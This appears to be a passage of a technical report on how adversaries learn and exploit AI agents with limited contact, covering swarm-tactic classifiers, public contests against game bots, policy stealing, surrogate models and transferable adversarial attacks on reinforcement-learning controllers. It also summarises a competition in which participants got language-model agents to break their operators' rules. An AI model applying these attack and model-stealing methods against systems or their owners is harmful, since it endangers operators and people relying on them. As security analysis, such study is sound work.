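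*Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2024) simulates ten armed drones attacking ten unarmed defenders in two dimensions. The defenders' only purpose is to make the attackers manoeuvre and so reveal how they operate. In this report's terms, the attacking swarm is the victim, and the defenders are the adversary trying to infer its decision rule.

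The attackers use one of four tactics. In Greedy, each attacker goes for the nearest target, while in Auction the attackers communicate and divide the targets among themselves. Greedy+ and Auction+ choose targets in the same ways, but the attackers aim at the point where they will intercept a target instead of its current position. The researchers simulated 1,200 engagements with each tactic. They trained neural networks on part of this data to identify the tactic from the attackers' positions and velocities, then tested them on engagements not used in training.

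The best networks classified the tactic correctly 97 percent of the time after 20 time steps, about 15 percent of an average engagement, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Watching for 58 steps improved accuracy by less than four percentage points. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose as the swarms grew from 10 to 100 drones, since more attackers provide more evidence. The velocities contained nearly all the information, and removing the positions did not reduce accuracy.

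The 58-step networks' accuracy fell to 80 percent when the researchers added 50 percent noise, meaning that the typical error in an attacker's velocity was half its normal top speed. The errors were random, so they largely average out over 58 steps and ten attackers. A jammer that shifted every measurement the same way might do more damage. The noise mainly hid how the attackers steered and had much less effect on whether they appeared to divide up targets.

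The network needs only part of a single engagement, far less interaction than any search described so far, mainly because it has only four possible tactics to distinguish. If tactics varied along ten independent yes-or-no attributes, there would be 1,024.

### What the swarm result assumes

The low number of observations also depends on conditions that an enemy would not supply. Every attacker in a swarm uses the same tactic throughout. The defenders see each attacker's complete path and never confuse two attackers whose paths cross. Most importantly, the true tactic is always one of the four that the network can report. Because the network divides 100 percent of its confidence among those four, it would label a swarm using a fifth tactic as one of them, perhaps with high confidence.

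Peltier and colleagues took their training and test data from the same simulator. They looked for real data to use instead, and the closest they found was from the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, an American competition between drone swarms. It had only about ten engagements, with vehicle failures and communication problems, and they judged it of little value for their purpose. If drones flown openly by one's own side yield so little usable data, an adversary should expect even less on an enemy's drones. It would need thousands of simulated engagements before the first real one, and would have few real ones to check the simulation against.

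### Moving so that the attackers give themselves away

In the first study, each defender flew in a straight line at a random speed and heading. The follow-up, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2025), chooses the defenders' paths to make the attackers' reactions as revealing as possible. The networks first train on more varied engagements, with 1 to 15 defenders, five patterns of defender movement and different levels of noise, which makes them more accurate when conditions change.

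A program simulates how the attackers would react to any proposed set of defender paths under each of the four tactics. It gives each reaction to the trained network and records the probability the network assigns to the correct tactic. The score is the sum of the four probabilities, with a maximum of 400 percent. The program then adjusts the paths to raise the score, while keeping the defenders within their permitted area, below their maximum speed and acceleration, and a safe distance apart. The same calculation can show the fewest defenders needed to identify the tactic with a given confidence.

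The defender's path affects how easy it is to tell whether an attacker is steering toward the defender's current position or toward the intercept point. If the defender flies straight at the attacker, both points lie in the same direction, so the attacker steers the same way under either rule. If the defender crosses the attacker's path at 40 percent of the attacker's speed, the directions to the two points differ by about 24 degrees. At 5 percent, they differ by only 3 degrees, which noise could easily hide.

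The optimised radar probes work the same way. In both cases, the adversary looks for the action to which its competing hypotheses predict the most different reactions, so it must be able to simulate the victim's reaction under every hypothesis. Simulation moves most of the interaction offline, but an error in the simulated tactics then affects both which paths the adversary chooses and how it interprets the reactions.

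### From a rule to an exploit

Correctly inferring the victim's decision rule doesn't by itself show how to beat it. If the defenders identify a swarm as Greedy, they know that several attackers will tend to chase the same nearest target, which suggests that a decoy might draw them away from a ship. Whether the decoy works depends on facts that the label doesn't include, such as how fast the attackers turn and how close they must get to fire. Similarly, the radar studies recover a set of utilities and mention jamming or deceiving the radar as a possible next step, but they don't design an attack and measure how often it succeeds.

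The missing details can decide the outcome. In *Defense Against Adversarial Swarms with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021), Walton, Kaminer and colleagues calculated how defenders should move to protect a valuable ship or base from a swarm. Small errors in the assumed swarm parameters ruined defences that had been optimised without allowing for them. These defences rely on the swarm being where the model predicts at each moment, and a slightly wrong parameter can make that prediction wrong.

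Measuring parameters precisely takes far more observation than identifying a tactic. Watching for longer may not be enough, because a parameter that governs how attackers behave at close range affects their behaviour only when they get close. The adversary can instead plan for a range of parameter values, which makes its defence less effective against any one value but means it still works if the estimate is slightly off. Copying the victim's whole policy would remove the need to guess which parameters matter, but it takes even more data.

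Probing can still shorten the later search, because a defender that has identified a Greedy swarm can drop every countermeasure that makes sense only against other tactics. It then has to try the rest on real attackers to find out whether any work.

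## How many attempts people and programs needed in live contests

A few public contests show how long it takes to find out what works against a live agent. The people who played OpenAI's Dota bots, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar and the poker program Libratus had no copy of the agent to practise on, so they could learn only by playing it, watching others play it and comparing notes. One professional beat AlphaStar in his first game against that version, while four poker professionals found no strategy that kept working against Libratus in 120,000 hands.

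### OpenAI's one-against-one Dota bot

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a bot for one-on-one Dota 2. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results over five days in August 2017. Six current and former professionals played it 30 times and won three games.

The professional Pajkatt won one of them by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot usually judged well who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. OpenAI added this set of purchases to the bot's training. Sumail, a top one-against-one player, won the other two. He lost six games to the newest version, then won two out of three against the previous day's version. The six earlier games may have helped him, but the older version was also weaker.

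OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament try to beat the bot by any means. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit:

- Players got the bot's own foot soldiers to chase them around the map by the dozen, until the bot's undefended tower fell.
- Players bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot at the start, which gave them an early kill.
- Several highly rated players killed the bot in the opening moments with a series of precisely aimed attacks.

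The third took a lot of skill, but the first two depended mainly on knowing the trick. OpenAI expected it could fix all three much as it had fixed the problem with the wand. One test player who kept beating the bot had already begun to lose after the developers made the training games more varied, for example in the characters' health and speed (OpenAI, 2018).

### OpenAI Five's public Arena

OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat the one-against-one bot. To find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2019) invited the public to play against it from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena. The agent did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team played against the same policy. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, predicted that with so many people trying, somebody would find a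 simple trick that the agent handled badly.

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against the agent, and that 29 teams won 42 of them. They counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the agent, including some that players left before the game had properly begun. The agent lost about 1 percent of the 4,117 games that teams finished. The first human win came in game 459, after just over six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

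One team won ten games in a row, almost certainly because it had found a repeatable method. If every team had a 1 percent chance of winning each game, ten straight wins would be practically impossible. Even at 24 percent, the win rate GamesBeat reports for teams with at least one victory, the chance of such a run is less than one in a million.

The other 28 winning teams won 32 games in total, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Those single wins may have come from ordinary good play. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says three other teams each won three games in a row, but OpenAI's totals don't include enough wins for that.

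ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team that won ten games avoided group fights, which OpenAI Five was very good at, and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. The players killed the agent's foot soldiers before these could reach their base, so a game rule kept their buildings much harder to destroy. They also used invisibility, which the agent handled poorly, to attack buildings and escape. When they exposed the Ancient, the building whose loss ends the game, the agent was slow to defend it. Berner and colleagues describe a similar weakness in early versions of the agent, which fell far behind when opponents avoided early fights.

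This method looks like an exploit, because strong human teams know how to deal with invisible opponents and defend their Ancient. But it didn't visibly spread, although players were discussing the agent's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the community had catalogued every weakness and nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. Most of the 115 players who beat the agent held the game's highest rank, so copying the method probably took skill as well as knowledge. The Arena also closed after three days, which left little time to practise.

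Only three teams had won by game 1,000, compared with about six expected from the overall win rate. Later teams may have learned from earlier ones, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army and sees only the areas near their own units. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, five games to none. AlphaStar's co-lead David Silver explained in Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) that MaNa had little chance to learn the program's habits because he faced five different agents.

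In January 2019 MaNa played a sixth agent live and won. According to Synced, he kept threatening it with small groups of units, and each time the agent made the mistake of bringing its army back to deal with them, while its economy fell behind. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* gives more credit to careful scouting and to an army of Immortals, which overpowered the agent's many Stalkers.

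If Synced is right, MaNa needed only one game because he could run several trials within it. Each raid showed him how the agent reacted, and the agent's policy did not change between raids.

However, the agent that lost was a prototype. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says that the agent had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as humans do, whereas the earlier agents saw everything visible to their units at once. DeepMind's internal ratings showed it to be almost as strong as the earlier type of agent. MaNa played it only once, so nobody knows whether his approach would have worked again.

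In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report DeepMind's later tests of AlphaStar. The final version ranked above 99.8 percent of human players after 30 further online games with each of the game's three races. It played under an anonymous account against opponents chosen by matchmaking, so nobody could study it on purpose. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation under repeated play. They had also trained other agents to look for weaknesses in the main ones, so the easiest exploits were probably gone before the public played against it.

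### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. In January 2017, four professionals who specialised in the game played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days. They had unusually good conditions for finding a weakness. They studied and planned together throughout the match, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, recalls in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that every evening the developers gave the players a log of the cards Libratus had held in each hand.

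All four professionals still lost, and Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open a hand. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reports that the professionals reviewed the day's hands every night but found no consistent way to win.

One likely reason is that weaknesses did not last. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the game has about 10^161 decision points, so Libratus prepared responses only to certain bet sizes. In the first two of the four betting rounds, it usually rounded any other bet to the nearest size it had prepared for. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but rounding $150 to $100 could be a serious mistake.

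Each night, a program picked out the opening-round bets that the professionals had used most and that were far from any size already in Libratus's strategy. It calculated responses to these bets and added the finished responses to the strategy in the morning. Sandholm said that it repaired the top three holes each night. The professionals played about 6,000 hands a day between them, so an exploit that relied on an unusual bet might earn money for only a day or so.

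Nobody tested the professionals against a version of Libratus without these repairs, so the match doesn't show how much the repairs mattered. In the last two betting rounds, Libratus calculated a new response to the exact bet it faced. In a small poker variant, a similar technique cut exploitability from 1.465 big blinds per hand to 0.119. The professionals may have had few large weaknesses to find.

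Luck also made weaknesses hard to confirm. Brown and Sandholm put the chance of a result like theirs arising by luck alone at 0.0002, which implies that winnings on a single hand typically vary by about 14 big blinds. A tactic that earned a tenth of a big blind per hand would then need about 77,000 hands before its profit was twice the typical error, or almost 13 days of play by all four professionals at 6,000 hands a day. An earlier match fits this estimate. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the program Claudico lost to four professionals by just over 0.09 big blinds per hand, and the result was still on the edge of statistical significance after 80,000 hands.

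The nightly logs offered a faster way to learn because the professionals could see which cards Libratus had held when it made a large bet. They could study its decisions directly, without waiting for the winnings to average out.

### Modelling an opponent with hidden cards

Programs that try to exploit their opponents usually have no such log. Ganzfried (2025) explains in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that modelling an opponent is simple when nothing is hidden. A program starts with a guess about the opponent and updates it by counting. In rock-paper-scissors, it might begin with a count of one for each move. If the opponent then plays rock six times, and paper and scissors twice each, the counts become 7, 3 and 3. The program predicts rock with probability 7/13, or 54 percent, and plays paper. In a game like chess, it can keep separate counts for each position.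 Revising an initial guess in proportion to the evidence is called Bayesian modelling.

Hidden cards make it harder to learn an opponent's strategy by counting its actions. In Kuhn poker, a game often used for testing, each player gets one of three cards, a jack, a queen or a king. When the program holds the queen and bets, a sensible opponent folds every jack and calls with every king, so it folds half the time. An opponent who tosses a coin folds equally often. The program sees the opponent's card only after a call, when a sensible opponent always shows a king and the coin-tosser shows a jack half the time.

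If all cards were visible, the coin-tosser would have about a 3 percent chance of acting like a sensible player for five hands in a row. With hidden cards, the program needs five calls for the same confidence, which takes about ten hands, or twice as many. The effect can be much larger in full poker, where a player may hold any of more than a thousand two-card hands and the program also learns nothing about the opponent's cards when it folds.

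A Bayesian program handles a hidden card by adding up the probabilities of everything the opponent could have held. In large games this takes too much computing, so programs instead draw a limited number of complete strategies in advance and, after each hand, give more weight to those that predicted it better. The most successful version, Bayesian Best Response, then plays the best response to the weighted average.

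Ganzfried proved that this method can fail to learn an opponent's strategy even if the opponent never changes and play continues forever. Suppose the opponent plays rock 80 percent of the time, but none of the strategies drawn in advance plays it more than 50 percent, so no weighted average of them can reach 80 percent. The program may still do well, because paper is the best move against both the opponent's real strategy and the program's estimate of it.

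The program does worse in his second example. The opponent plays all three moves equally often, which is the exact average of the three strategies drawn in advance. As evidence accumulates, the program puts nearly all its weight on the single strategy that fits best, rather than settling on that average. That strategy plays rock 20 percent of the time and paper and scissors 40 percent each. The program therefore keeps playing scissors, with predicted winnings of 0.2 a round, but its actual winnings average zero. An opponent who noticed could switch to rock and win every round.

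More interaction can't correct a model that can't represent the opponent's strategy, just as the swarm classifier could never output a fifth tactic. Ganzfried's method searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits both the starting guess and the observations. It converges on the opponent's true strategy if that strategy stays the same and the observations provide enough information about it.

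### Probing early or playing safely

A program can also vary how quickly it gathers information. One earlier approach to a small poker game began with a long period of random play in which the program never folded. This reveals more of the opponent's cards but loses a lot of chips. If probing loses 0.2 big blinds per hand for 5,000 hands and then improves results by 0.1 big blinds per hand, the program needs another 10,000 hands to break even. If it plays that opponent for only 12,000 hands in total, it would do better not to probe.

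The program in Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick's *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022) plays an equilibrium strategy for a set number of hands while it records what its opponents do, then switches to the best response to its model of them. This is safer than probing because the program plays well while it learns, but it learns more slowly. In three-player Kuhn poker, it won significantly more than every opponent tested, including several that played exact equilibrium strategies.

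Exploiting an opponent is risky even when a program has a good model of them, because the opponent can change strategy and exploit the program in turn. Brown and Sandholm gave this as their reason for having Libratus fix its own weaknesses and mostly ignore those of the professionals.

### Preparing responses in advance

A program needs far less interaction if its responses are prepared in advance and it only has to choose among them. Ganzfried and colleagues describe a system by Bard and colleagues that did this for limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. Its developers used a database of more than 8.4 million hands, with every player's cards visible, to model several poker programs, and calculated a strong response to each. During a match, the system tried these responses and shifted towards the ones that were earning the most. It did well against programs that weren't in the database.

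The developers could prepare those responses because they had records of millions of hands played by similar players, with no cards hidden. An adversary without such records would have to simulate the hands, and the responses would be only as good as the simulated opponents.

*L2E* (2021), short for "learning to exploit", trains a program to adapt quickly to new opponents. Against each of many artificial opponents, the program plays a few games, adjusts its network, and plays again. Training rewards its performance after the adjustment, so it ends up with a starting policy that needs only a few games to become an effective response. A second procedure generates the practice opponents, searching for ones that are hard to exploit and different from one another. In small poker games and a simple football game, the trained program adapted to unfamiliar opponents after little play.

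The adversary therefore plays a very large number of training games before its handful of games against the victim. None of the training games involve the victim, which is a great advantage if the adversary can rarely play it. But the method works only if the victim's weaknesses resemble some that came up in training, and an agent can be unusual in far more ways in StarCraft or on a battlefield than in a small game.

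### One person's attempts and everyone's

The largest count of attempts comes from a public competition against language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email or customer accounts by following written instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 such agents to break their operators' rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. This average doesn't show how long it takes to find a first exploit, because a participant who has found one can reuse it with small changes.

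The researchers then collected the most effective attacks and tried them on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. So few attempts were enough because the competition's participants had already searched for attacks that worked.

| Agent and opponents | Attempts in total | Attempts per person or team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-one Dota bot, professionals | 30 | 2 to 10 | 3 wins |
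| One-against-one Dota bot, tournament visitors | over 1,000 | – | 3 kinds of exploit |
| OpenAI Five, public teams | 7,257 | 2.3 on average | 42 wins, 10 of them by one team |
| AlphaStar's early agents, two professionals | 11 | 5 and 6 | 1 win |
| Libratus, four professionals | 120,000 | about 30,000 | no player finished ahead |
| Language-model agents, public competition | 1.8 million | – | over 60,000 successes |

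The total number of attempts better reflects how hard an exploit is to find than the number per person, which better reflects how hard it is to use. A typical Arena team played two or three games, far too few to search for an exploit. If a group shares its findings, only one member needs to find an exploit, provided the agent stays the same and the others have the skill to copy the method. Both conditions held when human Go players learned the ring exploit from game records.

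An agent's owner can also pool the attempts made against it. Libratus chose what to repair based on the combined bets of all four professionals, so when they agreed on a promising bet and all began using it, they made it more likely that Libratus would have a response to it the next morning.

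## Surrogate models and the transfer of exploits

Libratus's developers could repair its weaknesses overnight because the professionals had to look for them in games against Libratus itself. An adversary can avoid this by obtaining or building a stand-in for the victim, called a surrogate model. It can search for exploits on the surrogate for as long as it likes, then try them on the victim. If an exploit also works on the victim, researchers say that it transfers.

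The adversary could then run a search as long as the one behind the ring exploit entirely against the stand-in. It needs the victim only to find out which exploits transfer and, for some stand-ins, to gather the data to build them. Suppose it has found ten exploits, each has a 20 percent chance of transferring, and those that transfer work 30 percent of the time. If the chances of transferring are independent, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one exploit transfers, and trying each one up to nine times takes at most 90 encounters. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because all ten exploits may fail for the same reason if the stand-in differs from the victim in some important way.

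An adversary that captures the victim's equipment may have an exact copy to work on. Otherwise it has three options:

- It can train its own agent for the victim's task, without any data from the victim.
- It can train an agent to imitate recordings of how the victim behaves.
- It can take a public or commercial model that it thinks resembles the victim.

### What knowledge of the victim is worth

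In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, measured how much less effective an attack on an image classifier becomes as the adversary knows less about the classifier. They trained a small convolutional network to label 73 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases a classifier's error. An adversary without the target's weights has to train its own classifier, use it to calculate the pixel changes, and hope that they also fool the target.

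| What the adversary has | Fall in the victim's accuracy | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 65 points | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 63 points | 10% |
| The network's design | 58 points | 15% |
| The training data | 57 points | 16% |
| None of these | 55 points | 18% |

Full knowledge added only ten points to the damage. When the researchers also blurred the least informed adversary's training images to imitate a different sensor, the attack lost another two points. The middle rows differ so little that another run might change their order.

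These figures suggest that keeping a classifier's weights secret protects it only slightly. Zhang and colleagues considered a defence in which the owner trains several models on separate parts of its data and switches to another if an adversary steals the current one's weights. According to the table, switching would restore at most about ten points of accuracy. Each model would also have less training data, and they judged that the defence would generally do more harm than good.

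The experiment doesn't show how well exploits transfer between agents in general. The researchers warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend similar tests on the models that armed forces use. Both classifiers sorted similar pictures into the same ten classes and had learned to give the one correct answer, so they probably made similar distinctions. Two agents, by contrast, can be equally good at a task and still behave very differently.

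An exploit against an agent may also depend on a long series of reactions. If the victim reacts as the surrogate did 95 percent of the time, it will do so 20 times in a row 36 percent of the time and 100 times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. An adversary that repeats a fixed series of moves will therefore usually fail when the series is this long, but one that can adjust when the victim does something unexpected will succeed much more often.

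### Replacing the real policy with a substitute

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on agents prepared with and without access to the victim's policy. One test used Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The researchers ran nine attacks that altered the images the playing agent received. They prepared each attack once with full access to the victim's policy and once with a substitute policy, which the adversary could train in the same game without any access to the victim.

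The table shows the average score of one victim, which scored 427 when nobody attacked it. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Attack | How it works | Score, prepared on the victim | Score, prepared on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Treats each image separately | 41 | 130 |
| S-T | Attacks only at moments that look critical | 44 | 69 |
| AdvRL-GAN | Uses a generator trained by reinforcement learning | 38 | 48 |
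| AAT | Takes its own earlier alterations into account | 7 | 20 |

Every attack was weaker without access to the victim's policy, but all of them still worked. FGSM cut the victim's score by about 90 percent with access and about 70 percent without it. AAT, the researchers' own method, cut it by 98 percent with access and 95 percent without. He and colleagues suggest that FGSM loses more because its alterations fit details of the substitute that the victim doesn't share. AAT also estimates how each alteration will affect later rewards, and it limits those estimates so that errors in the substitute can't inflate them too much.

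Results also varied more from run to run with a substitute. For AAT, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.6 to 7.2 points. That matters little to a researcher who averages ten runs, but it matters more to an adversary with only one or two attempts.

The substitute had a great advantage because it learned in exactly the same game as the victim, with the same images, controls and score. Someone building a substitute for an enemy drone would first have to guess what the drone's sensors measure, how it moves and what its designers rewarded. The experiment therefore measures how much less effective an exploit is when it is developed against a substitute policy, but not the further loss from training that substitute in an inaccurate copy of the victim's environment.

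### Copying a policy from recordings

An adversary with recordings of the victim can try to make its surrogate behave more like the victim. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, did this with agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. Their adversary recorded the state, action, reward and next state for 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 of the victim's steps. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so these recordings equal two, five or ten full-length episodes.

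The adversary's copy first learned to imitate the recorded actions and then practised for 100,000 steps in the adversary's own version of the task. The researchers looked for small changes to the input that made the copy choose a different action, and applied the same changes to the victim's input. The table shows the number of steps in a 500-step episode on which the victim's action also changed.

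| Algorithm that trained the victim | 5,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 1,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

With ten episodes of recordings, the changes transferred on about a third of the steps. With two episodes, they hardly ever transferred to the first victim and transferred less than half as often to the others. Both are very small amounts of data compared with what the Go attacks used, but pole-balancing is also a very simple task, in which the agent observes a few numbers and can only push left or right.

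Behzadan and Hsu also used the copies to decide when to interfere and which wrong action to provoke. About six to eleven interventions per episode took away almost all of the victim's score, even with only 1,000 recorded steps. But they assumed that every intervention would produce exactly the action the adversary wanted. To train the attack, they also ran the real victim, and used the copy only to judge which action was worst. The result shows that a rough copy can be used to distinguish good moves from bad ones in a task with two possible moves.

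Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, began by identifying the algorithm that had trained the victim. They trained 250 agents with five common algorithms and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each agent. They then trained a neural network to identify the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. It was right 82 percent of the time on the pole-balancing task, and 72 to 80 percent of the time on agents with different training settings or a larger network. The attacker needs a recording of the victim only when applying the trained network to it, and one episode can be enough.

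The adversary then trains two networks against each other. One is the copy, which acts in the task, and the other is trained to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the victim's. The copy is trained to make this harder. Chen and colleagues obtained copies that scored as well as the victim. For one victim, the copy's action probabilities nearly matched the victim's in 97 percent of the situations tested. Copies trained with the wrong algorithm rarely reached the victim's score.

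The researchers also trained an agent from scratch with the victim's algorithm but without imitating the victim. This agent behaved quite differently from the victim, so knowing the task and the algorithm isn't enough to reproduce a policy. That knowledge may still be enough for some attacks. In the Atari game Pong, changes to the input transferred more often from agents trained with the victim's algorithm than from agents trained with other algorithms.

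Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the victim's episodes the copying stage used. They also assume that the adversary can run the victim whenever it wants and start it in different situations, which is reasonable for a robot that anyone can buy but not for an enemy weapon.

### Why copies are least accurate where exploits lie

A copy learns from the situations in its recordings, and exploits tend to lie outside them. The simulated runner had never practised against a blocker that lay on the ground, so recordings of its normal bouts would not show how it reacts to one. A copy trained on them would have to extrapolate from ordinary blockers. The original runner also had to extrapolate, but from different experience, so the two could easily react differently.

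The copy's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a copy chooses the same action as the victim in 97 percent of situations, and an exploit depends on 0.1 percent of all situations. The copy could be wrong in all of that 0.1 percent, and correcting those errors would raise its accuracy only to 97.1 percent.

One of Chen and colleagues' tests shows the effect, although they ran it for another purpose. Some owners train an agent to respond in a fixed way to a few situations that never occur in its task, so that they can later check whether a suspected stolen copy responds the same way. The researchers copied agents that each had five such situations. The copies did as well as the originals in the normal task but did not reproduce the hidden responses. This helps a thief remove the evidence, but an adversary looking for exploits would have lost the kind of odd behaviour it was looking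 for. A flaw that grows out of the victim's ordinary behaviour might survive copying better than these artificial responses did.

Copies also have flaws that the original agent lacks, and a search for anything that beats the copy will find these just as readily. The harder the adversary searches, the more likely it is to find an exploit that relies on the copy's mistakes. It can reduce this risk by training several copies separately and keeping only the exploits that beat all of them. This removes exploits that rely on one copy's mistakes, but not those that rely on mistakes all the copies make because some situations are missing from the recordings.

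The remaining remedy is to record the victim in unusual situations. To create them, the adversary must behave strangely in front of the victim, which again requires contact with it.

### Training with an imitator beside the victim

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) applied this approach to the simulated wrestlers, kickers and runners that Gleave and colleagues had attacked. The adversary trains against the real victim, and a second network, the imitator, learns from the same matches to predict the victim's next action. The imitator therefore learns how the victim reacts to the adversary's strange behaviour as that behaviour develops. The adversary receives the imitator's prediction along with its usual observations of the game.

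Bui and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the imitator can fall short against an adversary other than the one it trained with. The limit grows with the square root of a standard measure of how much the two adversaries' policies differ. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when an imitator that has seen only ordinary opponents faces an adversary that behaves very differently.

The table shows how often each adversary won.

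| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | Later method without an imitator | Method with an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| Blocking a runner | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo, humanoid robots | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo, four-legged robots | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator made a large difference in one game, a modest one in another and almost none in the other two. In the four-legged sumo game, the last two methods produced draws rather than wins, and avoided defeat in about 80 percent of bouts. Results can vary considerably between experiments. For example, Gleave and colleagues had reported 86 percent for their own best blocker.

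In the humanoid sumo game, the researchers then hid the victim from the adversary, leaving it only the imitator's predictions about the victim. The adversary still won 66 percent of bouts, while adversaries trained without an imitator won at most 3 percent when they couldn't see the victim. The imitator could still see the victim, so its predictions carried some of the missing information, but the result suggests that the adversary had learned to rely on them.

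The real victim took part in all 35 million steps. At 500 steps per bout, that would be 70,000 bouts, more than in the original attacks. The imitator made the exploits stronger but did not reduce the adversary's need for contact with the victim. Reducing it would require the adversary to train mostly against the imitator and return to the victim only occasionally, and the imitator's errors would then matter much more.

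### An attack prepared without querying the victim

The attack on simulated cars and drones by Fan and colleagues comes closest to what an adversary with few encounters needs, because it can be prepared without contact with the victim. The adversary trains three networks beforehand: a substitute controller (π); a motion model (f), which predicts the next sensor reading from the current reading and an action; and a danger score (c). The adversary trains the danger score to output −1 for readings from the safe recordings and +1 for readings from the adversary's own practice.

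At each step of the attack, the adversary looks for the alteration δ to the current sensor reading o that makes this quantity as large as possible:

c( f( o, π(o + δ) ) )

The substitute controller chooses an action based on the altered reading, and the motion model predicts where that action would lead from the vehicle's true situation. The danger score measures how much the predicted result differs from safe operation. The adversary owns all three networks, so it can calculate how each number in δ, the change to the reading, affects the score. It adjusts δ in 25 small steps to raise the score, keeping each number within a fixed limit, and then passes the altered reading to the real controller.

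The preparation relies on the adversary's practice as well as on recordings. The practice supplies examples of unsafe or clumsy operation, which the danger score needs to compare with the safe ones. When the researchers replaced the danger score with simpler scores calculated from the recordings alone, the attack became weaker in 9 of 12 conditions. In one driving task, for example, the number of unsafe steps fell from 97 to 63.

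The next table shows the average number of steps per episode on which the vehicle broke a safety rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary. For each task, the researchers tried three limits on the size of the alteration.

| Task | Steps in a full episode | No attack | Smallest alterations | Largest alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | 300 | 1.1 | 81 | 125 |
| Car driving along a corridor | 300 | 0.1 | 2 | 257 |
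| Drone flying in a circle | 300 | 0.2 | 27 | 55 |
| Drone flying along a corridor | 300 | 0 | 9 | 256 |
| Car on a simulated road | 1,001 | 0.01 | 8 | 12 |

In three of the 15 conditions, all in the corridor tasks, random alterations of the same size did more harm than the attack. In seven others, the attack outperformed even two methods that used the victim's internal estimates of safety or reward. Task performance was a poor warning sign. On the simulated road, the car's score fell by only 4 percent under the strongest attack, so an owner who monitored only the score might not notice that the car was speeding.

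The attack typically caused about as many violations when the adversary used recordings of another controller for the same task as when it used recordings of the victim. In the car corridor task, where violations were rare, the victims' own recordings gave the adversary an unusable danger score, while recordings from another controller produced a strong attack. The adversary therefore needs recordings of a controller performing the task safely, but that controller need not be the victim. Fan and colleagues did not test recordings of a different task or of a vehicle that moves differently. An armed force would face that case if it could record only its own drones.

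The researchers also attacked a small wheeled robot that steered itself around an indoor track by camera. Under attack, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of 300 steps. It never left the track in 20 runs without an attack or in five with random alterations. Two other attacks, which also used the substitute controller but tried only to make it act differently, drove the robot off the track in 10 of 25 runs.

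The researchers measured damage as the share of steps on which the robot broke a rule or was already off the track. With full access to the victim's weights, both their attack and one of the simpler ones caused over 80 percent damage. With only the substitute, the simpler attack fell to 35 percent and theirs to 65 percent. The aim of an attack can thus affect how well it transfers. An alteration that only changes the substitute's action may have no effect on the victim, or a harmless one, whereas one that pushes the robot towards danger depends partly on how the robot moves, which is the same whichever controller is driving. However, there were few runs with full access, and the drop for the researchers' own attack was small enough to be due to chance.

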